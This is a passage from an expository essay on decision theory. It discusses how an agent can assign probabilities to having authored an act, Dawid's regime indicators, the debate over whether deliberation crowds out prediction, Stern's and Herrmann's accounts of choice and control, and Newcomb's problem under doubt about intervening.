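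To allow for this, she needs another variable for how the picker was chosen. If she thinks the coin and the scheming dealer are equally likely, she can average the two cases. After "left", her probability of having picked is then 8/17. If she doubts that those are the only two possibilities, she could add a third and average again.

So she can still have a probability despite the regress, because a finite stack of doubts with a prior at the top is equivalent to one larger prior over every combination of its variables. The regress does show that her answer always depends on some outer model that she is not currently questioning. Treating the choice as an intervention, as Ortega does, also relies on such a model, because it assumes that the choice was hers.

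### Interventions as variables in causal modelling

Statisticians have their own reasons for using a variable that records whether someone intervened. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives two equivalent ways to calculate the effect of setting a variable. One is to delete the equation that normally determines it. The other, which Pearl had used two years earlier, is to add the intervention to the model as another variable and condition on it in the ordinary way. The second method doesn't require a view about how probable the intervention was, because its prior probability drops out of the calculation once we condition on it having happened.

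Dawid (2020) makes such variables central to his approach in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*. His example is a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin and has records of other people's headaches. He uses a *regime indicator* with three values: someone makes the patient take the aspirin, someone prevents it, or things take their usual course (the idle regime). He also introduces a variable for the treatment each person was going to receive before anyone interfered.

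This second variable explains why observing and intervening lead to different beliefs. Suppose that evening headaches last longer and that people are more likely to take aspirin for them. In the idle regime, learning that someone took aspirin tells us both that they swallowed the tablets and that they were inclined to, which suggests an evening headache. If an experimenter imposed the treatment, we learn only that they swallowed the tablets. Likewise, when the dealer picks the left urn, the woman learns both which urn the ball will come from and which way he was leaning. If she picks it herself without looking, she learns only which urn the ball will come from, because no informed leaning was behind the choice.

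We can translate her authorship variable into Dawid's terms by assigning the dealer's picks to the idle regime and hers to two others, "set to left" and "set to right". A prior of 1/2 that she picked, with even chances of left and right, then becomes 1/2 for idle and 1/4 for each of the others. With her 90% habit, the last two become 0.45 and 0.05. So to get a posterior, she needs probabilities for what she would have done as well as a prior on authorship.

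Dawid would not give the indicator these probabilities. He writes that the decision whether to take the aspirin "does not have a probability distribution", because he will choose its value himself. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) similarly gives its regime indicator the logical status of a parameter, which specifies the distribution in force whether or not anyone knows which one it is.

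Neither point rules out a prior for the woman with the notebook. Somebody picked the urn long ago, so she isn't choosing anything. Bayesians routinely assign priors to unknown parameters, as Dawid does in the same paper for the average length of a headache with and without aspirin. A separate question is whether she could have assigned a probability to her own pick while making it.

The mathematics of regime indicators does not supply that prior, though. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) allows statements of independence to include variables that indicate the regime, which are not random, alongside random variables. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) adds that one must always condition on the non-random variables, except in the intermediate steps of a proof. One can therefore write the probability of a swap given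 left and given that the dealer picked, but not the probability that the dealer picked given left.

Dawid does treat regime indicators as random in the middle of a proof, but only as "a purely instrumental device", and he does not allow conclusions about their probabilities. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) argues that his inference from such a "fictitious" independence between indicators is not valid in general, although his conclusions hold because of the particular values that regime indicators can take. The woman's 4/9 is a conclusion about such a probability, so the device can't justify it. She needs a prior from another source, which in her case was the coin that decided who would pick.

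One of Dawid's results also explains why she could not distinguish herself from the coin-tosser. He calls the assignment of treatments *ignorable* if, once we know which treatment someone received, knowing which one they were going to receive doesn't help predict the outcome. He proves that when this holds, the distribution of the outcome given the treatment is the same in every regime, so the outcome can't be evidence about the regime. The coin-tosser's picks are ignorable, so a ball from the left urn is black with probability 1/2 whether he or she picked. The informed dealer's picks are not ignorable, and when he picks the left urn, the ball is black with probability 5/8. Researchers usually want ignorability because it lets them learn about treatments from records, but it also prevents someone from using the outcome to find out who acted.

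Dawid points out that we can't test for ignorability in records where everyone received the treatment they were going to receive. We would have to see people who were going to take aspirin and didn't, or the reverse. The woman does not have this problem, because she knows what is in the urns and how often the dealer swaps them, so she can calculate what blind picking would produce without having seen it.

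### Is "somebody made it so" just more evidence?

In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber argues that intervening and conditioning differ less than they seem to. Someone who observes that the left urn was picked learns that a proposition is true, while someone who intervenes also learns that it *has been made true*. By Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, we should condition on everything we have learned, so someone who intervenes should condition on the stronger claim. According to Huber, this turns at least one version of causal decision theory into a form of evidential decision theory that takes all the evidence into account.

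When the causal structure is known, his method conditions on the pick and each possible state of its direct causes, then averages the results, weighting each result by the probability of that state before the pick. In the urn game, the swap is the pick's only direct cause. Given "left" and a swap, the probability of black is 1/4, and given "left" and no swap, it is 3/4. A swap had probability 1/2 before the pick, so black has probability 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/2. The swap keeps its probability of 1/2, and both results match Ortega's figures for an intervention.

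This is still not conditioning on an event in the original game, because conditioning removes some outcomes and keeps the proportions among the rest. When the dealer picks, "no swap, left, black" is three times as probable as "swap, left, white". When she picks left blindly, both outcomes remain possible but are equally probable. To condition on "somebody made it so" in the ordinary sense, we have to add that proposition to the model and give it a probability.

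The authorship variable does this, so it fits well with Huber's view. He notes that a decision maker's total evidence often includes the information that she brings about the act all by herself. The woman with the notebook lacks this information. Her total evidence is the word "left", and she can use the mixture formula to work out what to believe from it. But Huber's formula gives only the belief she should have if she knows she picked, not the probability that she picked.

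### When the probability exists and when it can change

She has a posterior only if her outer model specifies how likely each possible picker was to be the one picking, whether this depended on the swap, and how each of them, including her, would have picked. If she has no idea how often she picks left, learning that somebody picked left gives her no definite likelihood for "I picked" unless she also puts a prior on her habits and averages over it. The evidence she finds must also have a positive probability in the model as a whole, because otherwise Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero.

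For that posterior to differ from her prior, she must also learn something that is more likely if one candidate made the pick than if another did. This could be the pick itself, if she has a habit that the others do not share, or the colour of the ball or the record of the swaps, if one candidate knew something that another did not.

When the urns don't help her tell two candidates apart, she needs a trace of the picker. Suppose that whoever picked also wrote the entry, and that the handwriting looks like hers. If she would write like that 90% of the time and the coin-tossing dealer 30% of the time, the odds that she picked rather than he did triple. If the odds started out even, her probability of having picked rises to 3/4, but the handwriting gives her no evidence about whether there was a swap.

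She will not become certain that she picked this way, because the dealer sometimes writes as she does. She would have to find something that no other candidate could have produced.

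## A bet on one's own next act

The woman with the notebook could estimate who had picked the urn partly because she knew that she picks left 90% of the time when she can't see the urns. That gave her the likelihood of "left" if she had picked. She could easily make this prediction about herself because the round was long over. It is less clear that anyone can make such a prediction about an act they are still deciding on. Several philosophers think they can't, or can't do so rationally, and one of their arguments is about a bet.

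### Why the stake spoils the measurement

Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's degrees of belief, or *credences*, by the bets she would accept. If she will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, her credence in rain is 70%. She should also be willing to pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 on the same terms.

Now suppose she is at a lecture, wondering whether to raise her hand and ask a question. She would pay $2 to avoid the embarrassment of raising it. A friend offers her tickets that pay out if she raises her hand in the next minute.

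| Ticket pays | Price | Price as share of payout | Net gain if she raises her hand | Does she buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1 | 25% | $3 | Yes |
| $2 | $1 | 50% | $1 | No |
| $100 | $97 | 97% | $3 | Yes |

If these prices measured her credence, refusing the second ticket would show that she thinks she is less than 50% likely to raise her hand, and buying the third would show that she thinks she is at least 97% likely to. But her choice depends only on the net gain. If it is more than $2, she buys the ticket and then raises her hand to collect. Before her friend spoke, she may have thought she was only 10% likely to raise her hand, but a good enough offer makes it nearly certain. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn raised this problem in 1977, and Wlodek Rabinowicz later made it precise, as Herrmann (2023) explains in his doctoral dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory*.

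A bet can also make an act less likely. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek says he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a million dollars depended on it, he would expect to be awake at 5 a.m., pounding his pillow.

Spohn concluded that there is no credence for the bet to measure, and called it absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's own control. Rabinowicz and Hájek concluded only that bets are a bad way to measure such credences. Their conclusion is more plausible, because Spohn's argument doesn't depend on the woman deliberating now. It would also rule out a credence about whether she will raise her hand at next month's lecture, which people who share Spohn's view usually allow. She can't change whether she raised her hand last month, so if she has forgotten, she can price a bet on it as she would price one on rain.

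Isaac Levi, the best-known defender of Spohn's view, argued that her betting rates would collapse to 0 or 1. In the philosopher James M. Joyce's reconstruction, she announces a number *p* and receives 1 − (1 − *p*)² dollars if she raises her hand and 1 − *p*² dollars if she doesn't. This rule works well for a bet on rain, because someone who thinks rain is 70% likely does best by announcing 0.7, which has an expected payoff of 79 cents, compared with 70 cents for announcing 1. But when the bet is on her own hand, she can get a full dollar by announcing 0 and keeping her hand down. Announcing 1 and raising her hand would also pay a dollar, but she would rather keep it down.

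Levi infers that the agent's credence in raising her hand is 0. Joyce replies that this is her credence once she has decided, and nobody denies that she may be certain by then. She may still have had a credence of 30% while she was deciding.

### Can she have a credence while she deliberates?

Levi calls the general thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, while someone is deliberating about her options, she can't rationally assign them any probabilities, not even 50% each. Other people can, and she can too before she starts deliberating and after she finishes.

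Spohn also argued that these probabilities have no role in deciding. The woman should choose the option she likes best, given what she thinks each would lead to, however likely she thinks she is to choose it. Joyce agrees that it would be a fallacy for her to reason that she should raise her hand because she is likely to. Hájek replies that some decision theories do use such probabilities. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, for example, an agent starts with probabilities for her options and uses them to calculate expected utilities. She then raises the probability of any option that does better than her present mixture, and repeats this until she settles on one.

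Hájek also points out that Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory uses probabilities conditional on an act, which are usually defined by dividing by the probability of the act. Herrmann considers this a minor role, because in Jeffrey's theory an act is worth the same whatever its probability. But even if Spohn is right about making decisions, the probabilities of one's own acts could be useful for something else, since the woman with the notebook wasn't choosing anything when she used her 90% habit.

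Levi defends the thesis against Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. His main argument is about what principles of rational choice are for. Suppose the woman prefers to keep her hand down and is certain that she will choose rationally. If she assigns probabilities to her options, she has to give raising her hand a probability of zero. But according to Levi, an act that she is certain she won't perform is not an available option. Only the options that rationality permits are left, so the principles of rational choice never rule any out. Levi wants the principles to be able to rule out options, so he gives up assigning probabilities to the acts she is choosing between.

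Hájek rejects several of these steps. The agent doesn't have to be certain that she will choose rationally, since she may have good evidence that she sometimes doesn't. Even if she is certain, she may not yet have worked out which option is rational. And being certain that she won't raise her hand doesn't make her unable to raise it. Joyce similarly says that an agent may have to consider an act when deliberating even though she is sure she won't perform it.

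Herrmann agrees with Joyce that acts can have probabilities, but he doesn't accept this last reply. He thinks it requires the agent to have a basic power to do something that, on her own theory of the world, certainly won't happen. The reply that she hasn't finished working out what to do is stronger because it doesn't require that power. Levi may be right that one option has a probability of 1 at the end of deliberation, but that doesn't determine what probabilities the options have before then.

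Huw Price starts from Ramsey's remark that a present volition is irrelevant to the past, and argues that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about what she will choose. Hájek answers that she usually has more evidence than an onlooker, because she knows how she has chosen in the past and may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect.

Hájek also describes unwelcome consequences of the thesis. Someone who is 50% confident in the morning that she will choose red wine at dinner would lose this credence when she started thinking about the choice, although she had learned nothing new. People would also have to give up credences about things other than their own choices. A man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq may be sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one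 about whether she will worry.

One of Hájek's examples concerns uncertainty about one's own agency. Suppose a woman knows a lot about some agent's decision and has credences about what that agent will choose. She then discovers that she is the agent. According to the thesis, her credences should disappear. If she only suspects she might be the agent, she could be sure of complying with the thesis only by having no credences about that agent's choice.

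Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common when someone takes time to update her beliefs. Before lunch, their detective Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. She finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75% during the afternoon, and she hasn't yet arrived at a new one. Liu and Price think deciding what to do is another such case.

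Liu and Price also have a deeper reason for the thesis, which comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. A person who is asked whether she believes it will rain normally answers by thinking about the weather, not by examining her own mind. Similarly, when asked what she is about to do, she normally answers by deciding. Liu and Price describe a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If she asks both questions about today, the second just repeats the first.

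Their version of the thesis therefore rules out less than Levi's. While someone is deliberating about an act, she can't also have a credence about it based on evidence about herself, but she can remember an earlier credence and have a partial intention that Joyce would call a belief. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about how to use words such as "credence" and "deliberation". Their *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that the thesis holds if we define credences by what people will bet, as Ramsey did, but that we can easily extend the definition to make the thesis fail. An agent who wants a posterior on authorship still needs a number for her own act, whether or not she calls it a credence.

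### A hand that might not be hers to raise

Suppose the woman takes part in an experiment. A hidden coin toss decides whether she or an electrical stimulator will control her arm for the next minute. Her arm is numb, so she can't feel which of them is in control. If the stimulator is in control, it lifts her hand half the time. Let *q* be the probability that she raises her hand if she is in control. If her hand goes up, the probability that she raised it is

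(1/2 × *q*) ÷ (1/2 × *q* + 1/2 × 1/2) = *q* ÷ (*q* + 1/2).

If *q* is 10%, this is 1/6, and if *q* is 90%, it is 9/14. If the thesis is true and she has no *q* while she deliberates, she can't use the formula to calculate how likely it is that her hand, if it went up, would be going up because she raised it. She also can't use the mixture formula from the urn game, because it needs this posterior as a weight. She does know that the probability is at most 2/3, since *q* can't be more than 1. An onlooker who knows her habits could still calculate an exact figure.

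She can calculate one too once she has decided. Suppose she decides to raise her hand, and it always obeys her when she is in control. The likelihood of her hand going up if she is in control is now 1. If it goes up, her probability that she raised it is 2/3. If it stays down, she knows that the stimulator was in control.

Unlike the woman with the notebook, she is right to use a likelihood of 1, because she chooses one outcome beforehand and the other outcome would count against her having been in control. Her hand goes up with probability 3/4 and stays down with probability 1/4, so her average posterior is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, the same as her prior.

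If she later finds a record that her hand went up, but has forgotten what she decided, she can estimate *q* from her habits. The thesis doesn't rule this out, because she is no longer deliberating. So if the thesis is true, there can be a posterior on who authored a past act, but not on who authors a present act while she is deliberating about it. The lack of a posterior affects her decision only if she needs one to decide.

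*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the weaker claim that if an agent is free to choose, it won't always be possible to predict her act, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. This wouldn't necessarily prevent her from having a *q*, since someone who can't foresee an act with certainty can still give it a probability between 0 and 1.

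### Stern's equal chances

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern proposes a condition on genuine choice that would give *q* a definite value. His own aim is to defend Glymour and Meek's idea that evidential decision theory gives the same recommendations as causal decision theory if agents treat their options as interventions. Stern points out that an intervention can be independent of earlier causes under every hypothesis about the objective chances and still not be independent of them in the agent's beliefs, because she may not know which hypothesis is true.

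His example involves two meteorologists. One gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai, while the other gives 40% for each. Both treat the two events as independent. A woman in New Orleans knows that one of them is right but has no idea which, so her credence in bad air is 60%. Then she sees rain. Because rain is twice as likely if the first meteorologist is right, her credence that he is right rises to 2/3. Her credence in bad air rises to 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 40%, or about 67%, even though rain in New Orleans has no effect on the air in Shanghai. In the same way, if she doesn't know how likely she was to raise her hand, raising it can be evidence about something her hand doesn't affect.

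This can't happen if every hypothesis gives her act the same chance. Stern considers two conditions that would ensure that they all do. According to *Chance Transparency*, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance of each option. According to *Chance Indifference*, a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance, so if there are two options, each must have a chance of 0.5 just before she makes up her mind.

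Stern needs Chance Indifference for cases where an agent already has evidence about an effect of her choice. In one such case, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight, and she is considering whether to smoke, which she would find unpleasant. An underweight baby is more likely to survive if the cause is its mother's smoking than if it is a genetic condition. Smoking would therefore be good news about the baby's genes, although it can't change them. With Chance Indifference, Stern can say that she doesn't have a genuine choice, because the oracle's information raises the chance that she will smoke above 0.5. Chance Transparency doesn't give this result, because she may know exactly what the new chance is.

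Stern doesn't discuss authorship, but Chance Indifference would have consequences for it. If "I raised my hand" means that she made a genuine choice between raising it and keeping it down, then *q* is 1/2, since she should match her credence to a chance she is certain of. In the experiment, her hand going up would then be no evidence about who raised it, because the stimulator also lifts it half the time. If the stimulator lifted it 90% of the time, her probability of having raised it would fall to 5/14, or about 36%. Chance Transparency implies only that she knows the value of *q*.

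This way of finding *q* has a problem, because the value depends on how we count her options. If she could raise her left hand, raise her right hand or keep both down, the chance of her raising a hand is 2/3. The method also doesn't fit the woman who picks the left urn 90% of the time. If her habit makes the chance of "left" 90%, she isn't making a genuine choice. "I picked" would then include both genuine choices and habitual picks, and she would need a separate prior and likelihood for each.

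Stern acknowledges the main problem with assuming equal chances, which is that people often approach decisions with dispositions from their upbringing, genes and personality. He expects some readers to say that equal chances are naive and probably false as an account of action, and he doesn't try to refute them. If they are right, he thinks their objection could start a new argument against the causal theorist's recommendations. For authorship, it would mean that a likelihood of 1/2 applies to few of the things people actually do.

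### Herrmann's desirability tracking

Herrmann asks instead how an agent's own beliefs could identify what she takes to be under her control. Jeffrey's theory treats acts as propositions with probabilities, like any others, but someone still has to supply the list of options. Herrmann wants to derive that list from the agent's probabilities and from how desirable she finds each proposition. He proposes that an agent takes herself to control whether something happens if learning that it would be better makes her more confident that it will happen.

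He applies this idea to a *partition*, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as "she raises her hand" and "she doesn't". Let U(A | E) be the desirability of A given E, and let L(E) be the event that E is what the agent learns. E can be true without her learning it. A partition satisfies *Strong Desirability Tracking* if, for each member A, there is some E that she could learn for which

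U(A | E) > U(B | E) for every other member B, and P(A | L(E)) = 1.

In addition, any E she could learn that makes a member the most desirable one must make that member certain when she learns E.

Herrmann's example comes from Keats's poem *Hyperion*. The titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo. Fighting is worthwhile if Apollo is alone, but not if his sister Artemis joins him. Hyperion can ask the prophet Phoebe whether Artemis will join. Phoebe is never wrong, but she may ignore him, in which case he fights.

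We'll assume that fighting is worth 10 if Apollo is alone and −10 if Artemis joins him, and that holding back is worth 0. Artemis joins with probability 1/4, and Phoebe answers half the time. Eight typical cases look like this.

| Artemis | Phoebe | Number of cases | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away | Answers | 3 | Fights |
| Stays away | Ignores him | 3 | Fights |
| Joins | Answers | 1 | Holds back |
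| Joins | Ignores him | 1 | Fights |

For "holds back", let E be "Artemis joins". Given E, fighting is worth −10 and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better. If Hyperion learns E, he is certain to hold back. Given only that E is true, the probability that he holds back is 1/2, because Phoebe may not tell him.

For "fights", E can be no information at all. He fights in seven of the eight cases, and fighting is worth an average of (6 × 10 − 10) ÷ 7, or about 7.1, which is better than 0. He also always fights when Phoebe ignores him, so the partition passes the test. Whether it rains would fail the test, because if Hyperion learned that his fields were dry, he might want rain more but wouldn't think it any more likely.

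Herrmann notices that Rabinowicz's bets fit the same pattern. A bet on an act makes the act more desirable, so the agent becomes more likely to perform it. This effect prevents the bet from measuring her credence, but it also suggests that the act is under her control.

It also explains how Hyperion can have probabilities for his own acts. His probability of holding back is 1/8 because he has a 1/8 chance of learning that Artemis will join. Once he has learned everything he is going to learn, one of his options has a probability of 1 and he has nothing left to decide. Herrmann accepts that this leaves no moment of genuine choice, but he thinks it preserves deliberation. His approach could also give the woman in the experiment a value for *q*. If the only thing that would make her want to raise her hand is thinking of a good question, and she has a 10% chance of thinking of one, then *q* is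 10%, rather than the 50% that Chance Indifference would require.

Herrmann has a weaker condition for partial control over two alternatives. Learning that A would be better, L(E), must make A more likely than the mere fact that A would be better, E. So P(A | L(E)) must be greater than P(A | E), but it doesn't have to be 1. The woman with the numb arm can satisfy this condition. Herrmann also applies it to a marathon runner who has evidence that she might give up even if she decides to run, an example Vavova discusses in her response to Hájek.

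These conditions come close to a criterion for action classification, because they use the agent's own beliefs and don't need a list of options from someone else. But they can miss something she controls. Suppose the woman at the lecture will raise her hand only if she gets a text message offering her the $3 gain, and the message may not arrive. Whenever she raises her hand, it is then worth $1 to her after subtracting the embarrassment, while keeping it down is worth $0. Raising her hand is therefore the more desirable act on Jeffrey's definition, even before she hears anything. Yet she keeps it down if no message arrives, which violates the last part of Herrmann's strong condition even though she controls her hand.

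The problem arises because Jeffrey's desirability measures how good it would be to learn that an act will happen, and learning that she will raise her hand would tell her that she will get the offer. Herrmann suggests that the conditional probabilities in his definition could be replaced with causal ones, but leaves open whether the desirabilities should also be causal. This example suggests that the desirabilities should be causal too.

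The conditions can also count something as under her control when somebody else does it. Suppose a butler reads all her letters and does whatever is best for her. When she learns that it will rain, a packed umbrella becomes more desirable and more likely, but the butler packs it. Herrmann leaves open whether his conditions are sufficient for control or only necessary. To exclude the butler's acts, she would need to know which effects of her learning result from her own deliberation, so she would already need a way to tell which acts are hers.

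Herrmann's definition also assumes that the agent can already distinguish her own observations from other events. Even if she can, the test applies to a partition, not to a particular event. When her numb hand goes up in the experiment, she can learn from the test that she has some control over whether it goes up, but not whether she raised it this time. To judge that, she still needs a prior and a value for *q*.

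## Newcomb's problem for someone unsure whether her choice is an intervention

Someone facing Newcomb's two boxes knows that she is the one choosing, unlike the woman with the numb arm, who didn't know whether she had raised her own hand. But she may not know whether her choice is independent of whatever the predictor used to forecast it. On Glymour and Meek's proposal, what she should do depends on whether it is independent.

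### One rule for both camps

Stern (2016), in his dissertation *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, explains the proposal with a causal diagram. The prediction and the choice are correlated, but the choice can't have caused the earlier prediction, and the predictor forecasts the choice without controlling it. So the prediction and the choice presumably have a common cause, such as the woman's past behaviour or state of mind. Her choice may also have causes that the diagram leaves out, including the decision she is reaching now. If one of these sets her choice and is independent of her past behaviour, that cause is an intervention.

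The *Causal Markov Condition*, the main axiom of this kind of modelling, implies that two variables in a complete enough diagram are independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or they have a common effect that the agent already knows. An intervention on the woman's choice normally has none of these links to the prediction. So conditioning on "I intervene to take one box" doesn't change her probability that the million is there, whereas conditioning on "I take one box" raises it to 99%.

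In both cases she conditions on an option, as the evidential theorist's rule requires. Glymour and Meek conclude that the two camps share this rule but disagree about causes, since the causal theorist thinks that deciding is intervening and the evidential theorist thinks it isn't. Glymour and Meek don't say which is right, but Pearl sides with the causal theorist, holding that agents should see themselves as intervening whenever they make a genuine decision.

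### How sure she would have to be

Suppose the woman has credence *p* that she is intervening. The natural way to extend the proposal is to calculate each option's expected payoff if she is intervening and if she is not, then average the two with weights *p* and 1 − *p*.

Let *m* be her probability, before she chooses, that the million is in the opaque box. If she is intervening, one box is worth $1,000,000*m* and two boxes are worth $1,000 more. If she isn't, and the predictor is right about 99% of people who don't intervene, one box is worth $990,000 and two are worth $11,000. The averages are:

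One box: *p* × 1,000,000*m* + (1 − *p*) × 990,000

Two boxes: *p* × (1,000,000*m* + 1,000) + (1 − *p*) × 11,000

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *m* and leaves

(1 − *p*) × 979,000 − *p* × 1,000.

This is positive if *p* is less than 979/980, or about 99.9%, so she should take one box unless she is almost certain that she is intervening. The break-even chance of *not* intervening is 1/980. Stern does the same calculation for a 95% accurate predictor and gets 1/900.

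| Predictor's accuracy with people who don't intervene | Break-even chance of not intervening |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1/980 (0.10%) |
| 95% | 1/900 (0.11%) |
| 60% | 1/200 (0.5%) |
| 51% | 1/20 (5%) |
| 50.05% | 1 (100%) |

The threshold is so extreme because taking both boxes costs her $979,000 on average if she isn't intervening and gains her only $1,000 if she is. If the transparent box held $500,000 instead, she would be indifferent at a 49% chance of intervening.

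 At those stakes, her answer would turn on a doubt that people might reasonably have.

The calculation assumes that *p* is the same for both options. She might instead think that people who intervene nearly always take both boxes, so that taking both would be evidence that she was intervening. But even if taking both boxes would prove that she was intervening, and taking one would prove that she wasn't, two boxes would be worth $1,000,000*m* + $1,000 and one would be worth $990,000. Two boxes would therefore be worth more only if she was about 99% confident beforehand that the million was there.

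### Where the doubt comes from

In the chapter "Decision and Intervention", Stern argues that the woman's credence should depend on why the predictor is accurate and why it sometimes fails.

If the forecast and her choice can't differ, she can't intervene, because an independent cause of her choice would sometimes make them differ. She also can't intervene if the predictor is right 95% of the time and its errors have no cause, because whatever she decides, her choice has a 95% chance of matching the forecast. Stern thinks she should take one box in both cases. In the second, her expected payoff is $950,000 from taking one box and $51,000 from taking both.

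Even when the predictor's errors have a cause, they may not give her a way to intervene. In another of Stern's examples, the predictor fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. She doesn't control the air pressure, so she should still be certain that she isn't intervening.

Other cases leave her with an intermediate credence. Suppose ten of 100 choosers have temporarily received a will free of earlier causes, although none of them can tell. The predictor is right about the other 90 and about half of these ten, so it is right 95% of the time. If she knows only this, she should be 10% confident that she is intervening. In another case, she might know that the predictor is 95% accurate, look into the reasons for its errors, and still have no idea whether they allow her choice to be an intervention.

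With Stern's numbers, the average advantage of taking one box is 0.9 × $999,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $899,000. She would get the same figure by using the predictor's overall accuracy of 95% and ignoring interventions, because that accuracy already includes the predictor's failures with people who intervene.

The predictor's record also limits how confident she can be that she is intervening. If people who intervene take one box as often as two, the predictor will predict half of their choices correctly, however it guesses. So if its overall error rate is 1%, at most 2% of choosers can be intervening. Unless she has evidence that she is an exception, her *p* should therefore be at most 2%, far below the 99.9% threshold.

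Stern gives no general method for arriving at *p*. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) ask the related question of what could justify a decision maker in equating actions with interventions in a causal model. They start from models that only map actions to probabilities of outcomes, and examine whether symmetry assumptions could justify equating the two.

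### Different ways of failing to intervene

Stern considers the weighted average but rejects it as a general rule. In his counterexample, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a Halloween zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so the two are correlated. But Moriah knows that her decision to dye her skin has nothing to do with her iron levels, so she shouldn't take the dyed skin as a sign of fatigue.

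Suppose that children obsessed with Halloween tend to have yellowish skin and to be ostracised at school, although the skin colour doesn't cause the ostracism. Moriah doesn't want to be ostracised and doesn't know whether she has the obsession. If she does, it may be influencing her decision, so she can't be certain that she is intervening.

Suppose 20% of children suffer from fatigue, compared with 60% of those with yellowish skin, and Moriah is 50% confident that she is intervening. Weighting the two rates by her confidence gives a probability of fatigue, if she dyes her skin, of ½ × 20% + ½ × 60% = 40%. But she knows that iron deficiency isn't influencing her decision, so the figure should be 20%. The average is wrong because it treats "not intervening" as a single possibility, in which her skin colour is evidence about all its usual causes, whereas her doubt is only about the obsession.

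Stern's replacement is *generalized interventionist decision theory*. It includes the agent's intention as a variable in the model and asks what might have caused it. The expected utility of an option *x* is

U(*x*) = Σ P(*K*) × V(*I* = *i*ₓ, *K*),

where the sum runs over the causal hypotheses *K* that she takes seriously. Each hypothesis consists of a causal diagram and the objective chances that go with it. P(*K*) is her credence in the hypothesis before she chooses, and V(*I* = *i*ₓ, *K*) is the value she expects if the hypothesis is true and she intends to do *x*.

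Moriah considers one hypothesis on which nothing in the diagram causes her intention and another on which the obsession does. She considers no hypothesis on which iron deficiency causes it, so her probability of fatigue stays at 20%. Suppose her chance of being ostracised is 10% on the first hypothesis and, if she intends to dye her skin, 30% on the second. If she gives the two hypotheses equal credence, her probability of being ostracised should be 20%, which gives her some reason not to use the dye.

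In Newcomb's problem, the new rule gives the same answer as the weighted average, provided her past behaviour is the only thing in the diagram that might have caused her intention. Her choice can then fail to be an intervention in only one way, and the threshold remains 979/980.

Whether a choice is an intervention depends on which variables the model includes, and the rule allows for this. Moriah's decision is an intervention in a model containing only skin colour, iron and fatigue, but perhaps not in one that also contains the obsession. A complete model of the universe would leave out no causes, so no choice would be an intervention in it. Stern takes for granted here that the agent will succeed in doing what she intends, and the doubt is about what causes her intention.

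### A button and a cigarette

Stern tests his rule on two cases in which people's intuitions seem to conflict. In the philosopher Andy Egan's case, a woman can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them but believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Most philosophers think she shouldn't press it, but a causal theorist who is almost certain she isn't a psychopath has to recommend that she does.

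Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 1 to her, her own death is worth −100, and her probability of being a psychopath is 0.1%. If she is certain she is intervening, pressing is worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100, or about 0.9, so she should press. If she isn't intervening, pressing means she is a psychopath and will die. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that she isn't intervening, pressing is worth 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 100, or about −0.1, so she should refrain.

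The other case comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who considered the hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself doesn't cause the cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers widely agree that if Fisher's hypothesis were true, someone who enjoyed smoking should smoke. Even many evidential theorists agree, arguing that a person can notice her own inclination to smoke, after which smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes. This defence doesn't work for every version of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor might foresee both her inclination and whether she will act on it.

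Under Stern's rule, she can have a reason not to smoke. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −100, and that when the gene influences the choice, 10% of those who choose to smoke get cancer, compared with 1% of those who don't. If she isn't intervening, smoking is worse by 8. If she is, it is better by 1. So she should abstain if the chance that she isn't intervening is more than 1/9. Stern accepts this result and tries to explain why so few people agree with it.

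He suggests that people assume by default that they are intervening, and question this only when something prompts them to. In Fisher's case, for anyone who intervenes, smoking is better by the same amount whether or not she has the gene, so she has no reason to think about her genes. In Egan's case, even a woman who is certain that she is intervening has to ask how likely she is to be a psychopath, and this may lead her to notice what pressing the button would indicate about her.

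Psychologists have found some evidence for such a default. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that people deliberate by imagining interventions in simplified causal models. Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, reported four experiments. In the first two, participants read scenarios and chose actions based on the causal structure rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices much as they treated interventions.

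These results fit Stern's explanation, but they don't show whether people are right to treat their choices as interventions by default. Stern thinks they would be wrong to do so in Fisher's case. Hagmayer and Sloman discuss self-deception as an example of faulty causal inference in choice.

### Choosing for one's intervening self

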